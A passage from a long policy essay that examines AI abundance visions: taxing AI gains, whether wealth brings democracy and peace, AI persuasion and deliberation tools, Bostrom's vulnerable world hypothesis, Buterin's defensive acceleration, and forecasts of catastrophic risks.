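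If AI doubles output instead, and wages still fall to 30, the owners gain 130 and the same bill is less than a quarter of their gain. Amodei is therefore right that fast growth should create the tax base for sharing. But the owners might not agree to pay, and they may not even live in the country. About 1.8 million people in the Philippines work in call centres and other outsourced services. If AI replaced them, the country would lose their wages, and much of the profit would go to California, where the Philippine government can't tax it. Amodei's plan for sharing benefits among allied countries covers trade, regulation and economic coordination, but doesn't include a share of the tax.

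In March, Altman suggested that measured output might plummet in a "forever deflationary world" because everything gets so cheap. People could live better on less money, but governments would face another difficulty, which Altman may not have meant to raise. They owe debts in fixed amounts of dollars or euros, and falling prices make those debts harder to repay.

In June 2026 Amodei suggested tax breaks for employers that avoid layoffs, grants for training, and wage insurance, which pays people the difference when they have to take a worse-paid job. If AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, he would add long-term income support, such as a universal basic income funded by taxing the relevant companies or raising capital gains tax. He also mentions universal capital accounts, which give everyone some investments of their own. He names no tax rates or payment levels. In 2024 he thought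 a basic income would be only a small part of the solution.

The United States offered a version of wage insurance to older workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade, and Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive found in 2024 that it got them back to work sooner and probably paid for itself. But wage insurance only works if there are lower-paid jobs to take, so it suits the early years of automation better than the world Altman describes.

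Altman was more specific than Amodei in *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021). He proposed that large companies hand over 2.5% of their market value each year in shares, and that landowners pay 2.5% of the value of their land. He thought this could pay every American adult about $13,500 a year within a decade. More recently he has suggested giving everyone a share of computing power instead, which they could use, sell or donate. But he also promises intelligence too cheap to meter, and if he is right, people would earn very little by selling their share.

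No national legislature appears to have enacted anything on this scale by late 2026. The closest American law is a small version of a universal capital account, created by the 2025 tax act, which puts $1,000 in an investment account for each child born from 2025 through 2028. At 7% growth a year, that would become about $3,400 by the child's eighteenth birthday, and adults who lose their jobs get nothing from it. The Marshall Islands began paying a basic income to all resident citizens in November 2025, but it pays only about $200 every three months, from a trust fund that the United States largely financed.

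### AI in the benefits office

AI could also make governments better at their work. Amodei imagines a patient, well-informed AI that gets people everything the law entitles them to and explains the rules they have to follow. The consultancy Policy in Practice estimated in 2024 that people in Britain leave about £23 billion of benefits unclaimed each year. But a finance minister may be slow to buy such a system if the budget assumes that this money will stay unclaimed.

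The best evidence from a poor country comes from Togo. During the pandemic, its government wanted to send cash to the poorest people but had no list of who they were. Emily Aiken and colleagues (2022) trained a program to estimate poverty from satellite images and patterns of phone use. The government paid people through their phones, so people without phones got nothing. Compared with the main alternative, paying everyone in the poorest districts, the program reduced the number of poor people left out by 4% to 21%. A full register of households would have done better, but Togo didn't have one and had no time to build it.

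Results from rich countries are harder to interpret. About 20,000 British civil servants tried Microsoft's AI assistant in late 2024 and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. A separate evaluation at Britain's trade department found that users were satisfied but found no solid evidence that they got more done.

Automation also makes it easier for a government to take money from people. From 2015, Australia's "Robodebt" scheme compared welfare payments with averaged tax records and automatically sent demands for repayment. The method was unlawful and often wrong, and it affected more than 400,000 people before the government dropped it. The software was much cruder than today's AI, and a more capable system would have corrected the calculations. It would not have fixed the main problem, which was that officials continued with the scheme after being warned about its legality.

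In September 2025 Albania's prime minister tried to remove dishonest officials from public procurement by appointing an AI system called Diella as the minister responsible. He promised tenders "100% free of corruption". Three months later, prosecutors accused the heads of the state agency that had built Diella of rigging tenders.

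## Whether abundance would itself bring peace and good government

Amodei notes in *Machines of Loving Grace* that corruption makes countries poorer and poverty breeds more corruption. Growth might break this cycle. A defender of the abundance visions could therefore reply to critics that peace and honest government are partly results of abundance, so the visions don't have to assume them fully at the start. People who are healthy, educated and comfortable would have less reason to join a militia and more time to monitor their rulers, so the first years of fast growth would make later years safer.

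The broad facts support the view that abundance would bring peace and good government. In 2008 every member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, was a democracy. James Fearon and David Laitin estimated in *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (2003) that a country a tenth of the way up the world's income ranking had about an 18% chance of a new civil war within a decade, while a country near the top had about a 1% chance. Abundance should also make great-power war less attractive, because a government that expects its country to be several times richer in ten years has far more to lose by fighting.

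### Amodei's version

Amodei accepts that technology and economic development tend to lead to democracy and peace, but he calls this "a very loose trend" with frequent and recent backsliding.

His hope also depends on his coalition of democracies first taking the lead in AI and opening channels of information that autocracies can't block. He expects a gradual shift towards democracy around the world only after that. A better quality of life should help, as it has to some extent in the past. Mental health, well-being and education are all associated with lower support for authoritarian leaders, and people want more self-expression once they have met their other needs. Better public services would make citizens less cynical about government.

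He also expects free information to weaken dictators, who survive partly because each citizen doesn't know how many others despise them. Srđa Popović, who helped topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia, has written about ways to change that. Amodei imagines everybody carrying an AI with superhuman versions of Popović's skills.

The point about mental health is the least tested of these. Treating voters' anxiety wouldn't necessarily change their votes, even if anxious voters may well prefer strongmen, and a ruler with enough police doesn't need their support. Amodei admits that his ideas about governance may be "unrealistically utopian". By January 2026 he also shared the worry behind the intelligence curse, that democracy may stop working once the economy no longer needs most people.

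### Rich countries and democratic ones

The American sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset made the classic case for a link between wealth and democracy in *Some Social Requisites of Democracy* (1959). Among European and English-speaking countries, he found that income averaged $695 a head in the stable democracies and $308 in the rest. In the economist Branko Milanovic's summary of the mechanism, rising income brings more schooling and a larger middle class, which lead people to demand democracy.

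The same pattern could arise without wealth creating democracies. Suppose dictatorships end at random in rich and poor countries alike, but new democracies survive only in the rich ones. After a few decades, most rich countries will be democratic and most poor ones won't. Przeworski and Limongi (1997), in *Modernization*, tested this explanation on 135 countries between 1950 and 1990 and found that it fitted the data better than Lipset's account. Growth didn't make a dictatorship more likely to become a democracy. But a democracy with an income below $1,000 a head, in 1985 prices, had an expected life of about eight years, and one between $1,000 and $2,000 about sixteen. No democracy fell with an income above $6,055 a head, Argentina's level shortly before its 1976 coup.

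This is probably the best evidence for Amodei's hope. The threshold is about $18,000 in today's money. Average income in sub-Saharan Africa, adjusted for local prices, is roughly $5,000, so growth of 20% a year would carry the region past the threshold in seven or eight years. That would make Ghana's democracy much safer, but it would not by itself make Eswatini, which is ruled by a king, democratic. Wealth also protects democracies better against military coups than against elected leaders who gradually weaken the courts and the press. Turkey was well above the threshold when Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights, downgraded it to "not free" in 2018.

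In *Income and Democracy* (2008), Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues doubted that income itself makes countries more democratic. They note that the United States is richer and more democratic than Colombia, but its history could have caused both, in which case getting richer wouldn't make Colombia more democratic. A fairer test is whether Colombia becomes more democratic when it gets richer.

To test this, they modelled a country's democracy score (0 to 1) using its earlier score, its earlier income, a worldwide trend, and a constant specific to that country. The constant accounts for whatever doesn't change about the country over the period, such as its colonial past, leaving only the country's own changes over time to be explained.

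Most of the relationship between income and democracy disappears when countries are followed over time. Across 147 countries in the 1990s, a country with twice the income of another scored about 0.13 higher on democracy on average. But within countries followed from 1970 to 1995, a doubling of income went with a gain of only about 0.02, which could easily be noise. The result was similar over the whole twentieth century in the 37 countries with long enough records. The researchers also found no effect from income changes due to past savings or growth in a country's trading partners, neither of which should affect democracy directly.

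The link between wealth and democracy reappears only over 500 years. Acemoglu and colleagues think countries took different paths at a few turning points, above all colonisation, and that some paths led to both wealth and democracy while others led to neither. Among former colonies, the link is explained by three facts that AI can't change: how densely people lived there before Europeans arrived, when the country became independent, and how far early law limited its rulers.

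Their method has a weakness, which they partly concede. Including a constant for each country removes the large, lasting differences in income between countries and leaves mostly small changes, where data errors matter more. *Income and Democracy. A Comment on Acemoglu, Johnson, Robinson, and Yared (2008)* argues that this approach was bound to make income look unimportant, and that a small change to it reveals a strong effect. In *The Democratic Transition* (2014), Fabrice Murtin and Romain Wacziarg used data going back to 1870 and found that primary schooling predicted democracy, and that income did too, but more weakly.

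*Income, Democracy, and Critical Junctures* (Cervellati, Jung and colleagues, 2012) found that income helped democracy in countries that had never been colonies and harmed it in former colonies. The two effects roughly cancelled out in the average across all countries. This is discouraging for Amodei's dream scenario, since European powers colonised nearly all of sub-Saharan Africa.

Even the finding that wealth protects existing democracies is in dispute. Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2007), in *Reevaluating the Modernization Hypothesis*, applied the same kind of test and found that income had no effect on whether democracies emerged or survived. Rich democracies have been remarkably durable, so wealth may still help them last. But nobody can say with confidence that a poor dictatorship would become freer by becoming richer, and China has become much richer without becoming freer.

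The historical link between wealth and democracy may have depended on how countries got rich, and AI could change that. In *Tearing at the Seams*, von Knebel (2026) reviews why elites agreed to share power. Growth often narrowed the gap between classes, so the rich had less to fear from voters who wanted to tax them. Their capital also became easier to move abroad, which limited how heavily it could be taxed. Rulers needed mass armies, and most European laws on universal suffrage were passed around the time of major wars. Employers needed educated workers. Von Knebel expects automation to reverse several of these conditions at once.

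### Trade, conquest and 1914

American governments have long promoted trade and democracy abroad, partly because they believe that liberal countries don't fight one another, as *American Grand Strategy and the Liberal Peace* explains. Gartzke (2007), in *The Capitalist Peace*, attributes peace mostly to the economy. He argues that development, free markets and similar foreign policy interests reduce wars and armed disputes, and he finds that democracy no longer seems to matter once he controls for them.

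One reason is that conquest is less profitable than it used to be. *Commercial Peace Update* (2005) quotes an earlier paper in which Gartzke points out that modern wealth is much harder to steal by force than farmland or early factories were. Open financial markets also help governments judge each other's threats. If a leader threatens war and keeps threatening it after investors pull their money out of the country, a rival learns that he is serious. That partly solves Fearon's problem of governments that can't credibly show their resolve.

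Gartzke does not think wealth always makes countries peaceful. Rich countries have less reason to fight their neighbours over land, but they can also afford to send forces far away to fight over policy. Reason magazine quotes his view that the capitalist peace won't prevent wars among developing countries while their governments tightly control the economy.

Gartzke's critics mainly object that he gives democracy too little credit for peace. Oneal and Russett (2001), in *Causes of Peace*, used records from 1885 to 1992 and credited both democracy and trade. *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace* tests whether Gartzke's economic factors are strong enough to explain the peace between democracies. If pairs of democracies fight a tenth as often as other pairs, another factor can account for the whole difference only if it is at least ten times as common in one group as in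 the other. Just one of his factors, financial openness, passed this kind of test, and only for the 1980s. If the critics are right, a one-party China made rich by AI would be no safer a rival than a poor one, and it could afford more weapons.

In 1913 Britain was Germany's largest export market, and Germany supplied almost half of Russia's imports. Norman Angell had argued in *The Great Illusion* (1910) that a conqueror could gain nothing from a modern economy, because its wealth rested on credit that an invasion would destroy. He was right that the First World War would not pay, but the governments still fought it.

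Erik Gartzke and Yonatan Lupu defend the theory in *Trading on Preconceptions* (2012). They point out that the war began between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, among the less integrated countries of eastern Europe, and that the powers with the closest economic ties had settled several earlier crises peacefully. Alliances then drew those powers into the war. This defence is reasonable, but it would be little comfort in a crisis over Taiwan, where two closely connected economies could also go to war over a third place.

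Dale Copeland argued in *Economic Interdependence and War* (1996) that trade keeps the peace only while governments expect it to continue. In the summer of 1941 the United States cut off oil to Japan, which had bought most of its supply there, and Japan attacked in December. The United States now restricts the sale of advanced chips to China, and in 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths, metals needed for many motors and weapons. The two countries still trade heavily, but each has seen how easily the other can stop.

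AI may also weaken the argument that modern wealth is hard to steal. An army that captured a software company used to gain little, because the engineers could flee or refuse to work. If an AI model does the engineers' work, an invader can take over that work by seizing the model and enough chips to run it, and a hacker can copy the model remotely. However, Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the Dutch company ASML and the chipmaker TSMC could remotely disable the most advanced chipmaking machines if China invaded Taiwan. An invader who knew that would expect to gain less from conquest, but might still want to deny the factories to everyone else.

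### Wages, loot and civil war

Poor countries have more civil wars, but civil wars also make countries poor, so to test whether poverty causes war, researchers need a change in income that war could not have caused. In *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict* (2004), Edward Miguel, Shanker Satyanath and Ernest Sergenti used rainfall, which fighting doesn't affect. Most people in the 41 African countries they studied lived off farming, much of it without irrigation, so a dry year cut incomes. Between 1981 and 1999, a drop of five percentage points in economic growth raised the likelihood of conflict the following year by about half.

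Antonio Ciccone objected in 2011 that the result depends on measuring the change in rainfall from one year to the next. A normal year after a very wet one counts as a bad shock, even though farmers have had enough rain. The method also captures only short swings in income, as Acemoglu and colleagues note, so it can't show what decades of growth would do. If the finding holds, it suggests that avoiding bad years matters as well as raising average income, so drought-resistant seeds might prevent more fighting than faster growth in the capital.

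Higher income can also increase violence, as it did in parts of Colombia during the war between the state, left-wing guerrillas and right-wing paramilitaries. Oeindrila Dube and Juan Vargas, in *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict* (2013), compared nearly a thousand Colombian municipalities from 1988 to 2005. When oil prices rose, violence rose in the places that produced oil. But violence also rose when world coffee prices fell by about two-thirds between 1997 and 2003, most of all in the places that grew the most coffee.

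Coffee takes a lot of labour to produce, so a high price means good wages, and a young man with good wages has more to lose by joining an armed group. Oil takes few workers, so a high price mostly raises local government revenue, which armed groups can extort. Dube and Vargas found that wages fell in coffee areas when coffee prices dropped, and that public revenue and kidnappings of politicians increased in oil areas when oil prices rose.

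Suppose a labourer earns $2,000 a year and an armed group offers him $1,500. He stays on the farm. Joining the group would pay better if a collapse in coffee prices cut his wage to $1,200, or if his wage stayed the same but an oil boom let the group offer $2,500. An economy could therefore grow quickly and still become more violent if the growth goes mostly into things that people can seize and very little into wages.

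AI would create wealth of both kinds. Some would be like coffee income, because a farmer who gets better seed and good advice on her phone earns more from her own work, and no militia can take the advice away from her. The profits of a datacentre are more like oil, because it employs few people and produces a great deal in one place. A militia would still struggle to use chips it couldn't power, repair or program. A general who captured the government would have less trouble, because he would also control the technicians, the power stations and the tax office. So AI wealth of this second kind is more likely to motivate a coup than a guerrilla war.

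Much of the early money will probably be of the second kind. Amodei imagines the AI industry earning about $3 trillion a year and producing personal fortunes well into the trillions. He also expects AI to displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Graduates who can't find a first job differ from Colombian coffee pickers, and few rich countries have armed groups that could recruit them. But the comparison still holds for a poor country with many educated young people in its cities and a government funded by fees from foreign AI companies.

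Better medicine doesn't necessarily make a country more peaceful either. Penicillin, new vaccines and DDT, which kills the mosquitoes that carry malaria, sharply reduced deaths in poor countries from the 1940s. Daron Acemoglu, Leopoldo Fergusson and Simon Johnson found in *Population and Conflict* (2020) that the countries that gained most in life expectancy also had more conflict over the next 40 years, probably because their populations outgrew the available land and jobs. Saving those lives was plainly worth it. Birth rates are now much lower in most of the world, but they are still high in many African countries. If AI brought the poorest countries half of its health benefits and none of its economic growth, conflict could increase again.

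### Five to ten years

South Korea is the sort of case Lipset had in mind. Its economy began to grow fast in the early 1960s under a general who had taken power in a coup. About 25 years later, in June 1987, office workers joined student protests in the streets, and the regime agreed to a direct presidential election. Taiwan, which grew just as fast, first elected its president directly in 1996.

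Amodei has suggested that AI could make autocracy unacceptable, much as the industrial revolution made feudalism unworkable. Britain's first water-powered cotton mills opened in the 1770s, and Parliament extended the vote to much of the middle class in 1832. Von Knebel quotes the prime minister, Earl Grey, as wanting the reform "to prevent the necessity of revolution". British women could not vote on the same terms as men until 1928.

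Powerful AI might shorten this delay by speeding up growth. But part of the delay had little to do with money. Children had to go to school and grow up, workers had to form unions, and ministers had to lose office a few times before people trusted that they would leave peacefully. In June 2026, Amodei himself compared politics to Treebeard, the tree-like giant in *The Lord of the Rings* who is slow to act.

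Fast growth can itself be destabilising. Mancur Olson argued in *Rapid Growth as a Destabilizing Force* (1963) that it moves people away from their families and villages, makes some newly rich and others newly poor, and leaves both groups discontented with the old order. Iran's economy grew very quickly for most of the fifteen years before its 1979 revolution. Amodei has a similar worry about the next few years. He wrote in January that if AI takes jobs and concentrates wealth, societies may have to face the other dangers amid public anger and perhaps civil unrest.

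To illustrate how much the timing matters, suppose the annual risk of a disaster large enough to ruin the promised benefits is 4%, an invented figure. The chance of at least one such disaster in ten years is then about 34%.

| What abundance does to the annual risk | Chance of a disaster within ten years |
|---|---|
| Nothing: it stays at 4% | 34% |
| Halves it from the first day | 18% |
| Halves it after five years | 26% |
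| Raises it to 6% for five years, then cuts it to 2% | 34% |

In the last case, abundance does bring peace, but it does not make the decade that produces it any safer. It would cut the risk in the second decade from 34% to 18%. So a defender of the visions could well be right that abundance will make the world safer by 2050, but wrong to expect this by 2032. An attack with an engineered virus could happen before anybody's income changes, and governments can fear a rival's lead before the first AI-designed cure reaches a clinic.

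### Tools for agreement and tools for persuasion

AI might improve politics sooner by helping people work through disagreements directly than by raising incomes. Amodei hopes it will help citizens find common ground, and mentions early work by the Computational Democracy Project, the group behind the online tool Polis. People on Polis submit short statements and vote on one another's, and the software looks for statements supported by groups that otherwise disagree.

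The best-known experiment is Google DeepMind's *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024), in which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues had small groups of British people write down their views on questions such as immigration. A model drafted many possible group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and put forward the one with the best overall support. Members criticised the statement and the model revised it. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of a human mediator 56% of the time, and groups were less divided at the end than at the start.

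In a larger trial outside the laboratory in early 2025, nearly 8,000 people in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, used Polis to say what their area should be like in 25 years. AI from Google sorted and summarised the results. Participants cast more than a million votes on about 4,000 ideas, and more than half of the ideas won at least 80% support. That is a surprising amount of agreement for an American county, but many of the ideas were about things like traffic and doctors, and people could agree without giving anything up.

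Agreement is harder to act on when the people with guns aren't part of it. In 2020 the United Nations held an online discussion with about a thousand Libyans to inform peace talks, using software that grouped their answers as they typed. The talks set a national election for December 2021, but it didn't take place because the rival factions couldn't agree on who was allowed to stand.

The evidence on persuasion is stronger. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, studied nearly 77,000 people in Britain who talked to 19 models about 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive. The most effective models packed their answers with factual claims, and the more persuasive they became, the more of those claims were false. *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025),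 by Hause Lin and colleagues, tested chatbots that argued for real candidates. One conversation moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. Opposition voters in Canada and Poland moved about 10 points.

Both studies probably overstate what a campaign could achieve, because the researchers paid people to have a political conversation that most would skip at home. Persuasion also isn't always bad for democracy. Thomas Costello and colleagues found in 2024 that a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth, and that the effect lasted at least two months.

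Tools for reaching agreement and tools for persuasion need much the same ability. A model that can predict which compromise a person will accept can also predict which argument will persuade her, and its operator chooses which to ask for. Parties, companies and governments have clear reasons to pay for persuasion. A tool for agreement needs a sponsor who doesn't mind what people agree on, and a town council planning its next 25 years is more likely to be that sponsor than a government fighting for its survival.

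Persuaders can also fake public agreement. Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues warned in *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (2026) that one operator could run thousands of lifelike online characters who remember past conversations, adapt to each community and make a fringe opinion look widely held. If these characters joined a consultation like Bowling Green's, the software would report their fake agreement as a real consensus.

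## How the dangers and their remedies act on one another

Each of the four dangers can make the others more likely. In April 2023, soon after civil war broke out in Sudan, fighters occupied the national public health laboratory in Khartoum and forced out its technicians. The World Health Organization's representative in the country warned that the building held samples of polio, measles and cholera. Trained staff could no longer get in to make the samples safe, though nobody has traced an outbreak to the laboratory.

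### From one danger to the next

Governments at war also make biological weapons. In 1942 Britain exploded anthrax bombs on Gruinard Island, off Scotland, and the island stayed off limits until 1990. Such programmes can outlast the wars that started them, and they have accidents. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people.

Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes a 2022 forecasting tournament in which participants predicted how many countries would be believed to have biological weapons programmes by 2050. Specialists in biological risk expected about ten. Superforecasters, who had outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions, expected seven. Many participants saw little military use for weapons that cannot be aimed, but some thought a country without nuclear weapons might want them as a deterrent.

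War gives rulers emergency powers, though they don't always keep them. The British parliament postponed the election due in 1940 by one year at a time, and each extension lapsed unless parliament renewed it. The election was held in 1945, and Winston Churchill lost it and left office. The day after an arsonist burned the German parliament building in February 1933, the president signed a decree that suspended free speech and protection from arrest. Adolf Hitler, who had been chancellor for four weeks, used it to jail his opponents. Unlike the British extensions, the decree had no end date, and it stayed in force until 1945.

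An attack can also lead to surveillance that lasts for years. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The government later used it to collect records of most Americans' phone calls, and Congress didn't stop this until 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed it. An engineered disease that killed a hundred thousand people would create much stronger demand for surveillance, and anyone who later seized power would inherit any surveillance system built in response.

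An attack could also start a war if the victims blamed the wrong country. In autumn 2001, someone mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, mentioned the letters at the United Nations in February 2003 while arguing that Iraq was hiding biological weapons. The letters were a small part of the case for war, but the most likely culprit turned out to be an American government scientist.

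### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck, because people have no policy for avoiding a black ball and can't put one back after drawing it.

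Nick Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A government could ban nuclear physics, but students would guess why, and foreign scientists would make the same discovery. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but only after several cities had burned. Nobody knew before doing the research that a real bomb would need kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, which are very hard to make.

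Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something highly illegal, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade, which neither COVID-19 nor the Second World War came close to causing.

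Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would try to cause destruction whatever the punishment. In a world of 8 billion, that is more than 8,000 people. If each could destroy a city, secrecy, better risk assessment and harsher sentences would all fail, because even a few successful attacks would be too many. A state would have to catch people while they were still preparing an attack.

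To show what this might involve, he describes a "freedom tag" that everyone wears around the neck. Its cameras and microphones send encrypted recordings to AI systems, which alert an officer to anything suspicious. He estimates that governments could monitor the whole world for $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. He also thinks that after the loss of a few great cities, the public might support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners.

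The system would also have to cover every country, since one unmonitored laboratory could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Bostrom compares a state that refuses to take part, even a well-run one that values privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates. A government that can't keep fighters out of its own public health laboratory could hardly run the system, so someone else would have to run it there. War between great powers needs a different remedy, a global authority strong enough to stop states from striking first. Bostrom notes that better control at home might even make wars worse, because the bloodiest wars depended on states that were good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their people.

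Bostrom says almost nothing about the drawbacks of the surveillance system he imagines because he considers them well known, and he warns readers not to infer that he thinks they are weak. These drawbacks are severe when the danger is a seizure of power. In his system, people and AI watch the officers for abuse, but a ruler who controlled the watchers would know about every plot against him before it began.

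Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, but he thinks nobody has good grounds to be confident that it is false. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a response to an early version, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned about relying too much on governance. The hypothesis also gives no date, and a black ball that somebody might draw in 300 years is a poor reason to put cameras on everyone in 2030. Bostrom's smaller proposals are easier to justify now. He suggests background checks for staff in some laboratories, and a few closely monitored firms that make DNA to order so that customers don't need their own machines.

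### Defences that need no guardian

In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, proposes almost the reverse of the freedom tag. He wants inventors to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, and to prefer those that work without a central authority. The name stands for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration".

He illustrates it with a new virus in 2042. Filters already clean the air in most buildings. A software update lets people's pocket air testers detect the virus, and within weeks any modern hospital can make a vaccine from public instructions. About 60% of people put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected. The outbreak ends in two months.

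Suppose, for illustration, that each infected person would normally infect three others, and that filtering the air halves this to 1.5. If the precautions of those 60% of people cut their part in spreading the disease by 60%, the figure falls to 0.96. Each round of infections is then slightly smaller than the last, and the outbreak dies out. Without the filters, the figure would be 1.92 and the outbreak would keep growing, so somebody has to install them before the attack.

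Buterin's argument is partly political. Where attack is easy, he expects either repeated catastrophe or a protector who takes charge permanently, and he thinks easier defence would reduce the need for one. He also argues that danger often comes from central authorities. He writes that several governments funded research that may have caused the COVID-19 pandemic, and that the World Health Organization was very slow to acknowledge that the disease spreads through the air. The pandemic's origin is still disputed, but the anthrax leak from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk supports his general point.

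Cleaning the air reduces the risk of a biological attack without making it easier to seize power, which few other remedies do. A weak government could also manage it more easily than a vaccination campaign, though it still requires buying filters and keeping the electricity on. It doesn't protect against missiles. Strong military defences can alarm a rival, and heavily protected datacentres might do the same.

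In November Amodei agreed that AI can help defenders, saying that AI systems "pointed in the right direction" are likely to be among the best tools against careless or malicious ones. The idea is attracting some funding. The OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* lists protection against engineered pandemics and cyberattacks among the four areas where the foundation will start.

The objection Buterin found most compelling is that these defences could take decades to build, while superhuman AI might be only a few years away. He would first let victims sue the users of a harmful AI, and perhaps the companies that supply or develop it. He would also consider making people liable if an AI hacked their equipment and used it to cause a disaster, which would give them a reason to secure it. But lawsuits seldom stop armed forces, which he thinks are the most likely to cause an AI catastrophe.

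If liability wasn't enough, he would want a way to cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Large AI chips could be built to run only with fresh signatures every week from three international bodies. The signatures would cover every such chip or none, so the bodies couldn't favour one country. Although he is committed to decentralisation, this plan needs three institutions that everybody trusts. Any one of them could shut down most of the AI on Earth, including the part that runs hospitals, by withholding its signature, and a great power that controlled one of the three could threaten its rivals with this. This power is still probably safer to hand out than control of the models themselves, because it can't be used to run a country.

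### Few hands or many

A company that keeps its model on its own computers can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. If a company publishes the weights, the numbers that make the model work, anybody can run a copy and strip out the safeguards.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) gives an idea of how much closed models might help reduce the risk of an epidemic. The institute asked specialists to suppose that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. The median specialist then put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 1.25%. With closed weights, safeguards that users can't easily bypass, and compulsory screening of DNA orders, the estimate fell to 0.4%, according to the institute's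 summary, close to the specialists' 0.3% baseline.

The full package lowers the annual risk of an epidemic with 100,000 deaths by about 0.85 percentage points. Assuming a seizure of power is equally bad, closing the models would be a mistake if it raised the annual risk of a seizure by more than 0.85 points. The real limit is lower, because some of the reduction comes from the DNA screening, which gives AI companies no extra power. It is lower still if a lasting dictatorship is worse than 100,000 deaths, as most people would probably agree.

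Altman worries more that control of AI will end up in too few hands, and he thinks fear of AI's risks could itself cause this. In August 2026 he told the podcaster David Senra that frightened people may feel a need to protect the world and conclude, "We should trade off a lot of liberty for safety". SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in too few hands* (2026) took this as a dig at Amodei, whose company had declined a month earlier to endorse open-weight models.

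The warning is reasonable, as the Patriot Act shows, but OpenAI keeps its strongest models closed too. Four months before the interview, Altman (2026) promised in *Our principles* to resist the concentration of power, but also foresaw periods when OpenAI would have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". He wrote that democratic processes, not only AI laboratories, should settle the key decisions. That leaves open who would decide that such a period had begun, though at present it would mostly be OpenAI.

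In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Dean Ball (2026) rejects both a world where any malicious individual can easily harm thousands or millions of people and a world where one company or a few companies control the economy. Ball works on OpenAI's Strategic Futures team but was writing in a personal capacity. He would allow collective action against a small class of serious risks and keep it as narrow as possible. This is a sensible standard, but people who accept it can still disagree about whether a particular model poses one of those risks.

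Governments may restrict access more bluntly, by nationality. On 12 June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). While such an order lasts, it blocks foreign attackers, but it also blocks users such as a malaria researcher in Nairobi.

Remedies for war also conflict with remedies for the other dangers. Amodei's entente strategy could protect the democracies from conquest, but it could also give China a reason to act before their lead becomes permanent. A government in a race has reasons to move its best AI work into one secret military project, where few people would notice a hidden loyalty or a laboratory accident. Buterin expects any safety law to exempt the armed forces. The slowdown Amodei now wants would ease some of this pressure if each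 side could check that the other had slowed down too.

### How likely forecasters think the dangers are

Researchers have surveyed specialists and superforecasters about several of these events. The wording of the questions matters a great deal, because "biological catastrophe" can mean 100,000 deaths or the death of a tenth of humanity.

For war, the main public source is Metaculus, a website where thousands of people post forecasts. Metaculus' *Will there be a "World War Three" before 2050?* showed 22%, or about 1% a year. *Composite model* (2026), an anonymous web page that collects war forecasts, listed Metaculus at 35% in June 2026, or nearly 2% a year, so the crowd's estimate varies over time. Mantic's *When will World War Three start?* reproduces part of Metaculus' definition, which requires at least 10 million deaths, so a war over Taiwan that stopped the world's chip supply and killed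 200,000 people wouldn't count. Stevens (2021) wrote a narrower Metaculus question, *Will there be a US-Russia war before 2050?* In December 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* (2025) included a question on whether China would invade, blockade or attack Taiwan's main island within six months.

| Event | Source and respondents | Specialists | Superforecasters or crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
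| Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths, in 2028 | Forecasting Research Institute, 2025; 46 specialists, 22 forecasters | 0.3% | Similar |
| The same, if AI matches a top team of virologists on a written test | As above | 1.5% | Similar |
| Engineered disease kills over 1% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | Williams, 2022 tournament | 10.25% | 4% |
| Engineered disease kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | Williams, 2022; 7 specialists, 73 superforecasters | 3% | 0.8% |
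| Engineered disease leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2100 | As above | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear catastrophe with over 10 million deaths, by 2045 | *Composite model*, citing an earlier survey | 5% | 1% |
| World War Three before 2050 | Metaculus; 3,300 forecasters | Not asked | 22% |
| War between the United States and Russia before 2050 | Stevens; 406 forecasters | Not asked | 10% |
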